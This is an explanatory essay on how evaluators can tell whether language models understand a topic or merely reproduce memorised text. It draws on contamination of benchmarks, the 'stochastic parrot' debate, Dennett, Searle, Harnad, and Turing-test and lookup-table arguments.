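# Telling understanding from rote reproduction in language models

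## Why a correct answer does not settle whether a model understands

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When asked to explain inflation or natural selection, they usually give an answer that a teacher would mark as correct and that would earn a student credit for understanding the subject.

Whether a model deserves credit for understanding has long been disputed, because it can arrive at a correct account in more than one way. One way is *rote reproduction*, which means giving correct statements about a topic by repeating familiar wording or points, without being able to use them beyond the cases in which one learned them. People do this too, but teachers have had a long time to work out how to catch it in people.

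### How a model learns to predict text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. For example, it should rate "salt and pepper" as more probable than "salt and computer" (Trott, *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, 2022). Early models did this by counting how often one word followed another, and they had trouble with basic grammar. Current models use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called *weights*. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text, split into words or pieces of words (*tokens*). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

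That stage produces a general predictor of text. Developers then usually train the same weights on instructions paired with good responses, and on human ratings of answers, as Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. After that the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

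Training does not specify how the network should predict the next token, and it tends to keep whatever lowers the error. If the same sentence appears thousands of times in the training text, storing it lowers the error. If a thousand essays on inflation follow roughly the same outline, learning the outline also lowers the error. When the right continuation depends on details that change every time, as in a sum, storing each case takes a lot of capacity and a general procedure works better. The network can use all three methods on a topic that many people have written about.

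### Three routes to the same answer

A schoolbook puzzle shows the difference. A driver goes to a town at 30 kilometres an hour and returns by the same road at 60. What is her average speed for the whole trip? The answer is 40, because she spends twice as long on the slow leg, but most people first guess 45.

A model could get 40 by *recall*, since the puzzle is very common, often with these numbers, and the model might have memorized the answer. It could use a *template*, a shallow recipe triggered by how the question looks. For a round trip, the recipe would be to multiply the two speeds, double the result and divide by the sum of the speeds (2 × 30 × 60 ÷ 90 = 40). Or it could apply the general *rule* that average speed is total distance divided by total time. If the town is 60 kilometres away, the trip covers 120 kilometres in three hours, which also gives 40.

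Now suppose the driver travels for one hour at 20 kilometres an hour and then for one hour at 80. Recall triggered by the familiar wording gives 40. The template gives 2 × 20 × 80 ÷ 100, or 32. The rule gives 100 kilometres in two hours, or 50 kilometres an hour, which is correct.

It takes both questions to see this. Someone who adds the two speeds and halves the sum also gets 50 on the second puzzle, and only the first puzzle shows that their method is wrong. Even the two puzzles together aren't conclusive. A model could have one template for equal distances and another for equal times. A further question, such as one that adds a stop for lunch, might expose that, unless the model has a template for lunch stops as well. A model with enough templates, each applied in the right cases, is hard to distinguish from one that uses the rule. This is one reason to take seriously the philosopher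 Daniel Dennett's view that understanding comes in degrees.

Real answers probably mix the routes, and evaluators have some terms for describing the mixture. *Memorisation*, which recall draws on, means retaining particular training text or answers rather than a rule that covers new cases. A *talking point* is a standard claim, example or caveat that appears in many texts on a topic and that a speaker can repeat without understanding it. For example, "correlation does not imply causation" is true and fits almost any discussion of statistics, but many people who say it could not tell a good causal study from a bad one. Because talking points can be reworded, a search for copied text will miss many of them.

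A *novel question* is one whose answer is unlikely to be in the training data but follows from the topic's principles. The second driving puzzle hardly qualifies, since textbooks often print it right after the first. A question about the average pace of someone who translates half a book at one rate and half at another is more novel and no harder.

### Why exams work for people

An exam is a small sample of what a student can do. A student who passes a first-year economics exam has answered perhaps a dozen questions. The examiner infers that she could have answered hundreds of others and can do much that the exam didn't test, such as following a newspaper argument about interest rates.

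A correct exam answer is usually good evidence that a student understands the subject, because students have poor memories for text, don't see the questions beforehand, and have a long syllabus to cover. For most of them, learning the subject is less work than memorising an answer to every question that might come up. When these conditions don't hold, exams become unreliable tests of understanding for people too. For example, if a teacher sets the same paper every year, students can get high marks by memorising the answers.

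Developers score and compare models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Many benchmarks resemble exams, and some are exams that people sit. But a model has very likely processed most of the exams published online, along with answer keys and forum threads in which students argue over the answers. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. Evaluators have methods for detecting it, but when they miss it, a high score may reflect memorisation. A network with billions of weights can also retain far more text than any student, so learning the subject is not clearly easier for it than memorising the answers.

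Keeping the answers secret would solve only part of the problem, because the wording of a test can reveal them. Trott gives the example of BERT, a language model from Google that did well on a test of inference between sentences. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the questions correlated with the correct answers. When they removed those cues, BERT's score fell to chance. Trott calls this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the person asking.

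A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its users say it measures. An exam can have construct validity for people but not for models, because examiners design questions around the mistakes people make, and a model may go wrong in other ways. Researchers have formalized this argument.

An exam score alone therefore can't show whether a model passed by recall. Many products also let the model search the web or consult stored documents, so a correct answer may come from a page the system has just looked up rather than from memory or reasoning. Lin cites a test of factual accuracy, FreshQA, on which adding such retrieval improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by between 32.6 and 49 per cent, with no change to the model. An evaluator needs to know whether the test is of the model alone or of the model with retrieval.

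### Generalising, understanding and being conscious

People who argue about whether a model "really understands" tend to treat three questions as one: whether its correct answers generalise, whether it understands, and whether it is conscious.

A model's answers generalise if it would also correctly answer new questions that depend on the same principle. Saying that they generalise is a claim about answers, so further answers can support or refute it. The driving puzzles test this claim.

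What such tests show about understanding depends on what understanding is. Lin separates *functional* understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human-like kind that comes with a body and experience. Lin credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but no human-like understanding. If someone means functional understanding, evidence of generalisation is most of what they need to judge whether a model understands.

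Trott describes two opposing views of whether behaviour can show understanding. On the "duck test" view, a system that behaves as though it understands probably does. On the "axiomatic rejection" view, understanding requires something that language models lack, such as a connection between words and the things they stand for, so no behaviour could establish it. But anyone who rules out understanding in advance has to conclude that every test a model passes was a bad test, including tests that psychologists use on people. The duck tester has to say how many tests are enough and what counts as a pass, and any number will look arbitrary. Trott leans towards the duck test because a scientific claim should be open to evidence. That seems right as a policy for research, though it doesn't show that the other side is wrong about what "understanding" means.

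The choice of words can also prejudge the matter. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, repeat a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He suggested naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone can be persuaded that G0034 implements some part of understanding. This is good advice even for people who, unlike Bender and Inie, expect the answer to be yes. Bender and Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task does not make a system intelligent.

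Consciousness is another separate question. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that the company's dialogue model LaMDA was sentient. Trott opens with this case but sets it aside, arguing that a usable account of understanding can't require sentience. Neither passing nor failing a test of knowledge settles whether a system has experiences. For example, a dog would fail an economics exam, but that isn't evidence about whether dogs feel pain.

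### The "stochastic parrot" and the reply to it

The best-known name for the position that language models do not understand is "stochastic parrot" (*stochastic* means governed by chance). It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about the costs of ever larger models, the biases in their training text, and the harm that fluent text can do when nobody is accountable for it. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

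The argument behind the phrase is that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only forms, so a model has no access to meanings. On this view, readers supply the sense they find in the model's output, out of a habit of imagining a speaker with something to convey. Proponents of the argument don't count success on tests as evidence against this view, because they think a large model can handle form well enough to "cheat its way through tests".

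They wrote when GPT-3 was the leading example, but the linguist Emily Bender has not changed her mind since. In an interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models manipulate only form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that readers imagine a mind behind the text where there is none.

The usual reply is that recombining text differs from copying it. Lin grants that models can reproduce snippets of their training data, especially famous passages and boilerplate, but points out that most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. This shows that a model is not just a giant lookup table. It is a weaker answer to the 2021 paper than it looks, because the stitching described there was never the same as copying. A comment under the 2026 forum post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* quotes one of the 2021 paper's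 co-authors as saying that such models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text". In the driving puzzle, the reply rules out recall as the whole explanation, but the model could still be using a template.

Stronger evidence would come from tasks where following familiar patterns of text produces a different output from following the meaning of the instruction. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) built such tasks in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules of invented languages to several models, without any sample output, and checked whether the models followed the rules. One task used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts included the list but asked for an ordinary English story. Others presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that merely echoed its prompt should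 have used the rare pairs about equally often in both cases. In the typical GPT-4o story, they made up 57 per cent of all letter pairs when the instruction called for them and 0.2 per cent when it did not.

The work is a preprint with partial results, and the two kinds of prompt were similar but not identical. The weakest model, a version of Llama without the later training on instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two kinds. The team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from its prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts, though it concedes that such searches can't prove a string is absent from a model's training data. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to show that models can sometimes follow the content of an instruction when familiar text favors a different response. They explicitly do not claim human-equivalent understanding.

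How much this weakens the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" depends on which version of the claim is meant. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* finds at least seven. One is that a model only tracks which token tends to follow which. The post calls this a fair description of language models in 2010 but false of current ones. Another is the empirical claim that a model's competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar material, which the post considers poorly supported. A third is that using language means being answerable to other people for what one says. Test scores are not evidence for or against this third claim, because it concerns a speaker's standing among other speakers.

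Some critics also reject the demand for meaning beyond text altogether. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) treats "grounded meaning" as a requirement of certain linguists' theories rather than of language, and sides with the linguist Mańczak, who holds that a language is the totality of its texts. If that is right, the objection that models have only form to learn from loses most of its force. But no number of correct answers will persuade someone who thinks that meaning needs a speaker with intentions. People on each side can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model understands, whereas further questions could settle a dispute over brittleness.

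## Whether understanding comes in degrees

The driving puzzle left open the case of a model with so many templates that its answers are hard to tell from those of someone who grasps average speed. It would be odd to say that any one of those templates gave the model understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that no single step ever brings understanding, and that it comes in degrees in both people and machines.

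If Dennett was right, "Does this model understand inflation?" may often have no yes-or-no answer. The evaluator then has to say how much the model understands. To do that, she needs to know what varies when one model understands more than another, which Dennett's argument doesn't settle.

### How Dennett reaches his view

In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (The Atlantic, 2012), Dennett argues that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing each showed that something can do a difficult task well without understanding it. Darwin's example was natural selection, which produces wings and eyes although nothing in the process knows what they are for. Robert MacKenzie, a Victorian critic, complained that on this theory one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett agrees that the theory implies this and says that it is true.

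Turing's exception was arithmetic. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated tables for navigation or gunnery. Turing broke that person's work into smaller and smaller steps, until none of them required understanding. If a clerk has trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, she can cross off one digit from each in turn and see which number runs out first. A machine can do that too, and if it does enough such steps in the right order, it does the clerk's whole job without knowing what a number is. Dennett calls this *competence without comprehension*, doing something well without grasping why it works. He had drawn the same parallel three years earlier in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009).

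Dennett told the website Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences rather than their source. Schools assume the reverse, and he remarks that people frown on rote learning because they expect a child's competence to come from her comprehension. He thinks they are nearly always right about children, but that the assumption is backwards as a general law. On his account, a physicist's answer also comes from mindless steps, in her neurons, so tracing a model's answer to mindless steps does not show that it is rote reproduction. Whether it is depends on how the steps fit together.

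Dennett then introduces the "sorta operator". A processor chip doesn't know what addition is, but it reliably adds when a program instructs it to, so Dennett says it "sorta" understands addition. In the same way, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. The word is useful for describing parts by the jobs they do. Someone writing a chess program, for example, can take it for granted that the chip adds. Such parts combine into larger parts that do cleverer jobs, and Dennett expects that at a high enough level those jobs deserve to be called comprehension.

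Dennett denies that this happens at any particular level. Before there were dogs there were sorta dogs, and no non-dog ever gave birth to a dog. He thinks the same of human understanding: a small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and he says he sorta understands E=mc². He uses the "sorta" operator again in his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). The blog post *Hold Your Definition* quotes his advice from that book to philosophers who want fixed boundaries: "We don't need to draw lines."

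*From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) traces the path from the first uncomprehending competences to human minds. In it Dennett compares a termite castle with the church it resembles, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Gaudí worked from a plan and no termite does, and Dennett credits language above all with making such planning possible. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* points to a puzzle, because Dennett also likens the brain to a termite colony, and the word "layers" doesn't explain how a colony of neurons could contain a planner. That is a fair complaint about the explanation, but anyone who thinks that brains consist of cells has to accept that planners somehow arose from them.

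In his 2017 book, Dennett also urged readers not to credit a creature with comprehension when competence alone would explain what it does. He doubted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would produce anything like superhuman intelligence within fifty years. That forecast looks much less safe now, but the gradualist argument doesn't depend on how fast machines improve.

### Scale, profile and threshold

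Even if every step from bacteria to astronomers was small, understanding need not be a single quantity of which astronomers have more. Dennett's own example of mammals shows why. Fur, milk and the mammalian jaw did not have to evolve together. An extinct animal with fur and a reptile's jaw would be "sorta" a mammal, and so would one with a mammal's jaw and no fur, but neither would obviously be *more* of a mammal.

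Some people who say that understanding comes in degrees mean a *scale*, a single quantity like temperature, by which any two learners can be ranked. Others mean a *profile* of separate abilities, each of which a learner can have to a different extent. People who hold a *threshold* view accept that the underlying abilities grow gradually but think that understanding begins at a certain point.

An invented example shows why the difference between a scale and a profile matters. Model A scores 95 for explaining inflation, 60 for predicting what will happen in new cases, and 40 for spotting errors in other people's arguments. Model B scores 80 on all three. With equal weights, A averages 65 and B wins. If explaining counts for 80 per cent of the total and the other two for 10 per cent each, A gets 86 and wins. The scores don't determine which weights are right, and the ranking is independent of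 the weights only when one model does at least as well as the other on every task.

Even writers who think understanding comes in degrees tend to give examples of uneven abilities. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, call the capacity for thought a continuum and criticise tests that a model can only pass or fail. But their example is that people who excel at logic may be horrible composers or struggle to read other people's intentions, and such people can't be placed at one point on a continuum.

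In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) propose a functional definition with a threshold, under which a model understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. Chess programs improved gradually over decades, but by this definition they came to understand chess only when they matched the experts. The threshold is clear and easy to apply. It is also conventional, like the pass mark in a driving test, and a program just below it hardly differs from one just above.

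Dennett claims that comprehension has no *principled* threshold, but gradual development alone doesn't prove this. Water cools gradually and still freezes at a particular temperature. Perhaps some abilities improve abruptly and together once a learner has connected enough of a subject, and an evaluator who saw that would have a reason to draw a line there. For language models, the safest starting assumption is a profile of separate abilities, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. If they do, the evaluator can simplify her report later.

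### What there is more or less of

Philosophers who study understanding often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. A person could know fifty true sentences about inflation without seeing that some of them explain others. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* describes wide agreement that understanding involves "grasping". It draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that someone who understands why something is true has the explanation under her "cognitive control", which means roughly that she can use the explanation as well as state it. Another philosopher, James Woodward, ties grasping to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" For inflation, that might mean saying what would have happened to prices if the central bank had raised interest rates a year earlier.

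If understanding lies in seeing connections, there can be more or less of it. In *Machine understanding*, an interdisciplinary review from 2026, Chen, Grimm and colleagues start from that idea but warn that accounts of understanding soon diverge. They illustrate this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the time squared, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right, while EQUATION gets 76 per cent because its formula ignores air resistance.

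Whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better depends partly on what understanding is. Someone who thinks it *is* good performance on the test will choose LOOK-UP, while someone who treats the score only as evidence of what goes on inside will probably choose EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. The choice also depends on the test. If LOOK-UP has entries for two and three seconds but none for two and a half, it has no answer for that time, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

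Chen and colleagues distinguish *model-based* accounts, which define understanding as having the right internal representations, from *ability-based* accounts, which define it as showing the right pattern of performance. The standard difficulty for model-based accounts is that a person might have Newton's law of gravitation encoded in her brain and constantly misapply it, and few people would say that she understood it. For ability-based accounts, it is that performance can depend on quirks of the test, and a finite set of answers never determines exactly which ability produced them. Some philosophers add a requirement about the system's experience or its history, such as past contact with the things it talks about.

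Each of these accounts gives "deeper" a different meaning. A theory with Newton's laws of motion and gravitation is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means success across a wider range of cases, including unusual ones. Under the historical requirement, a system that has received both pictures and descriptions of strawberries may understand them better than one that has received only descriptions. One system could easily rank above another by depth of principle but below it by range of success, which is another reason to doubt that there is a single scale.

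LOOK-UP reproduces answers by rote, and EQUATION shows what it lacks. Goldstein and Stanovsky make a related point about tables. A machine can store only finitely many answers, but human language allows endlessly many questions, so a system that only looks up answers must fail on some of them. To expose this failure, an evaluator, who can also ask only finitely many questions, has to find ones whose answers aren't stored.

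### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees but thought this made no difference to his argument. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't, and so did programs of this type. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

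Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, some of the writing is a story, some is questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. Only the narrow conclusion bears on what language models understand.

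Critics had told Searle that understanding has many degrees and kinds, and that some cases can't be classified. He agrees, and says he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he also says that his adding machine understands nothing, and he puts the computer's understanding at "zero". This is a good reply to a lazy sort of gradualism, because a concept can have borderline cases and still clearly not apply to some things.

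Searle and Dennett agree about how an adding chip behaves, but they disagree about whether it has even a small degree of understanding. Dennett says it "sorta" understands addition. For Searle, that is a figure of speech, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and no amount of figurative understanding adds up to real understanding.

The best-known answer to Searle is the *systems reply*: the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word, Searle argues. The computer scientist John McCarthy disagrees in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy accepts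 that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese but holds that Jekyll may, if he meets the other conditions for understanding.

Dennett thought that Searle's Chinese room gets much of its force from the way Searle describes it. According to the New Statesman (2024), he responded to it by coining the term "intuition pump" for a story that elicits an intuition without being a formal argument. He recommended changing the details of such a story to see whether the intuition survives. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes a passage from his 2013 book in which he changes the level of description. A description of a man shuffling squiggles has no place for comprehension. A higher-level description, which might mention how the program keeps track of the customer and his burnt hamburger, makes it easier to imagine that the system understands. Dennett adds that this doesn't show that the programs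 of Searle's day understood anything.

The systems reply identifies a gap in Searle's argument. A person could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and beat a strong player without knowing that it was a game, so the whole process can have abilities that the person running it lacks. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands it, though the systems reply doesn't establish that anything there does.

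For an evaluator, it matters more that Searle's room is not an example of rote reproduction. Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and says his argument applies whatever formal principles the program uses. A room whose rule book could handle any new story would pass every test of generalisation, and Searle would still say its understanding was "zero". People worried about memorised answers would do better to cite another thought experiment, which Chen and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ned Block. In it, a system uses look-up tables to mimic intelligence.

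### Harnad on grounding and feeling

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thinks Searle was right about systems that work only with text. Harnad (2024) sets out this view in *Language Writ Large*, in a written dialogue with GPT-4. He says that ChatGPT doesn't understand, and that nobody knows how it does so well without understanding.

Harnad's main objection is that a language model lacks *grounding*, a connection through the senses and through action between its words and what they refer to. Dictionaries define words with other words, so a person who had only a dictionary would never get from the words to the things they refer to. People can connect the word "cat" to cats because they have seen and stroked them. They can then learn further words from descriptions, but Harnad thinks this verbal grounding depends on the direct kind. He would want a robot that matched human abilities in the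 world as well as in conversation. Searle could run a chatbot's program in his head, but running a robot's program there wouldn't make him the robot, because seeing and handling things takes more than computation.

Dennett had raised a doubt about this in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, using Google Translate as an example. The system presumably had rich data on which words appear near "knife", such as "cut", "sharp", "weapon", "whittle", "butter" and "pocket", and on which words appear near those. Dennett asks whether this doesn't amount to a sort of grounding after all, and whether it isn't the only sort that most people have for "messenger RNA" or "Higgs boson".

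Hardly anyone has had direct contact with a Higgs boson, so the question is a good one, but Harnad can answer it with his point about parasitism. People who learned "Higgs boson" from words had already learned enough of the simpler words by looking and touching, whereas a model trained only on text learned none that way. Dennett's examples show that a speaker can understand a word without direct contact with the thing it names, but they leave open whether she could understand it without contact with anything at all.

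A lack of grounding is a weaker reason to doubt a model's grasp of a technical topic than its grasp of kitchen work. A model that had only read about knives might well misjudge how hard to press on a tomato. With inflation or natural selection, much of what an examiner looks for is a grasp of how the ideas depend on one another, and human experts also got most of that from reading and argument. Systems that take in images have some of the contact with the world that Harnad asks for, though far less than his robot would.

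Harnad's other objection is that it *feels like something* to understand that the cat is on the mat, and that GPT-4 doesn't feel. He grants that GPT-4 has the "doing" side of understanding to an astounding extent, and admits that nobody knows why doing everything a person can do would require feeling. Goldstein and Stanovsky illustrate the same difficulty with Z, an imaginary chatbot that excels on every possible test and seems to have no experience. They think that researchers who disagree about whether language models understand are often disagreeing about whether Z would. Since Z's answers are perfect by definition, an evaluator can't settle that question by testing it. Feeling is an unreliable guide to understanding even in people. Chen and colleagues note that people often have the sense of understanding something when they don't.

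### The pragmatist reply

Van Dijk and colleagues think critics who deny models "real" understanding seldom say what it is. If Searle secretly swapped places with a native Chinese speaker in his Chinese room thought experiment, the people outside the room would notice nothing. They are in the same position with everyone they meet, since nobody observes another person's understanding directly. People still attribute mental states to each other because it helps them explain and predict behaviour. Someone who sees a man running towards a bus stop, for example, can explain his running by guessing that he wants to catch the bus, and can predict that he will wave to the driver.

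Dennett calls this practice the *intentional stance*: treating something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which brings the idea into the debate over language models, notes that people usually resort to it when simpler explanations run out. A chainsaw's parts and functions explain how it cuts wood, but when it fails for no obvious reason, its owner may say that it "doesn't want to start". Van Dijk and colleagues argue that saying a language model "knows" or "confuses" something can be useful in the same way, and that this usefulness justifies it.

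Dennett didn't think this makes understanding a matter of convenience or of the observer's opinion. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* quotes him calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that can be discerned only by adopting the stance and seeing how well its predictions turn out. The paper raises a different problem. If beliefs are whatever the stance reveals, then explaining the stance by appealing to beliefs is circular. This is a serious gap in a theory of what belief is, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an attribution predicts well.

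Van Dijk and colleagues also concede that the usefulness of talking about a model's mental states depends on the community. A user may only need to guess whether the next answer will be reliable. Scientists want explanations that are simple and fit what they know from other fields, and they may find that talk of mental states is neither simple nor consistent with that knowledge.

The reply is most useful to an evaluator if she tests it against a rival hypothesis. "The model understands inflation" and "the model has absorbed the usual essay on inflation" both predict a good answer to "What is inflation?" But suppose she asks about an economy in which half of all wages rise automatically with prices, and the usual essay doesn't cover such an economy. The rote hypothesis then predicts a vague or mistaken answer, while the understanding hypothesis predicts a sensible attempt to work it out. If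 the rote hypothesis predicts the model's answers to such questions just as well, she has no reason to attribute more than rote learning to the model. Dennett's rule against attributing comprehension where competence would explain the behavior is much the same.

The pragmatist argument doesn't refute Searle or Harnad, but the kind of understanding they still say the model lacks makes no difference to which questions it gets right.

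### What a verdict has to state

If understanding is a profile, "The model partly understands inflation" gives a reader almost no information, because it is equally true of a model that fails one new question in ten and of one that fails nine. No likely result could show it to be wrong. Height is also a matter of degree, and a description like "fairly tall" would not be enough for a tailor.

A useful verdict on understanding has to state its *scope*, meaning the system and topic it covers. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying both first, then choosing a notion of understanding, checking that the evidence fits it, and narrowing the claim if the evidence falls short. The system might be one version of a model, with or without web access. "Economics" is too broad a topic if the evidence is a few dozen questions about prices.

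A claim about how much a model understands also has to name the abilities tested. Explaining an idea, predicting a new case and finding a mistake are different abilities, and a score on one doesn't measure the others. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 can score within the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam. That score alone doesn't show that it has the other abilities a lawyer needs.

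The *level reached* needs a number and something to compare it with. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest running the same item several times and rewording it, because a single output is a poor estimate of what a model can do. They also point out that a model with 51 per cent confidence in a wrong answer differs from one that is certain of it, a difference that is lost when both are simply marked "fail".

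The verdict on an imaginary model might read: "Without web access, this version explained the main causes of inflation correctly in 38 of 40 attempts. On 40 unfamiliar cases of first-year difficulty, it predicted the direction of price changes in 31 and found the planted error in 18. First-year students averaged 27 and 25 on the same two tasks. We did not test exchange rates or hyperinflation." Readers could disagree about whether this counts as understanding and still know what to expect of the model. They could also repeat the test and find that the verdict was wrong.

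An evaluator should sometimes give a blunt verdict, even though many models fall somewhere between understanding and rote reproduction. If a model recites the definition of inflation perfectly but does no better than chance on every new case, she should report that she found no ability to use the concept in those cases. If a school wants a yes or no before it lets a model tutor its pupils, she can set a pass mark, as long as she explains that she chose it for tutoring and describes the mistakes she expects from a model that barely passes.

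## How far questions and answers can show understanding

An evaluator who reports that a model handled 31 of 40 unfamiliar cases wants readers to infer how it would handle cases she never tried. The reasons exams are informative about students don't apply to a machine, so this inference needs other support. People have looked for it mostly in arguments about the Turing test.

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Interrogators can ask about anything, and most of the test's value as evidence comes from that freedom.

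### The quick-probe assumption

Dennett defended the Turing test in *Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay first published in 1985. He thought Turing had assumed that a system could not pass a short, unrestricted examination without also having the wider abilities that the examination samples. Dennett called this the *quick-probe assumption*.

He explained the idea with a joke test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat pike dumplings in crayfish sauce for lunch. These things are only signs of greatness. A city that offers them all on an ordinary day almost certainly has good libraries and hospitals too, because they all depend on having a lot of people and money. So a visitor with one free day can learn a good deal about the parts of the city she doesn't see.

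A test of understanding has to allow any question, as Dennett's experience with CYRUS shows. This program from the early 1980s answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the former US secretary of state. It could report when Vance's wife had last met the Israeli prime minister's wife. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, hoping the program would link the question to Indira Gandhi or Margaret Thatcher, it couldn't answer yes or no. Anyone who had asked only the questions its programmer expected would have been impressed. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) summarises Dennett's essay as concluding that the unrestricted test is strong "if well used" and that weakened versions of it are widespread.

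### A machine that stores every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block thought that even a perfect performance could come from a machine with no intelligence. McDermott (2013) describes Block's design in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The machine stores every possible conversation of up to an hour in which its side sounds like an ordinary person. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and types the next line. Block said this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", yet it would pass any test that lasted an hour or less.

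Block's machine is pure rote reproduction, but nobody could build it because there are too many conversations to store. If the interrogator uses only 10,000 different words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each place, there would still be 10²⁰ strings. Ten is a conservative figure. A standard estimate of the information in English, about five bits a word, is equivalent to 32 equally likely choices at each place, or about 10³⁰ strings.

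Meta trained a small version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text. If we treat tokens as words and suppose that each one began a different sensible twenty-word string, the training text would contain only about one in seven million of the 10²⁰ such strings. Twenty words make one longish question, but for a whole conversation McDermott allows the interrogator up to 85 words a turn, mostly common ones, and gets roughly 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over fifty exchanges, the total exceeds 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful.

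Block knew that the table would be enormous. He argued that if we can even conceive of such a machine, then sensible conversation and intelligence are logically distinct. The table's size does not affect that argument, but evaluators only have to deal with machines that exist.

### From a sample of answers to a compact system

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts Block's logic and asks what a test can establish if we tolerate a tiny chance of error. If someone throws a hundred darts at random at a board and 75 land in a red region, the region probably covers more than half of the board. Likewise, an examiner could say that a system has a general ability if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible questions. To test for this, the examiner could require sensible responses to 75 per cent of a random sample. With 100 questions, a system that lacks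 the ability has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing. With 1,000, the chance is at most about 1 in 10²⁷.

Shieber next links the ability to pass the test to the storage a table of answers would need. A table that covered only the questions in the test could be small. But if the questions aren't known in advance, the table must cover a large share of all possible questions, and their number multiplies with every extra word. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which he considers a generous estimate. A table of that size could cover a test of only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a test of about 800 words would exceed the table's capacity.

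The same calculation for a real model gives a much shorter limit. The small Llama has 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, enough for a table of questions up to seven or eight words long. A model a hundred times larger could fit questions only a little more than one word longer, because the length grows with the logarithm of the storage. So a model that can answer varied questions a few sentences long can't be looking them up in a table that has an entry for each.

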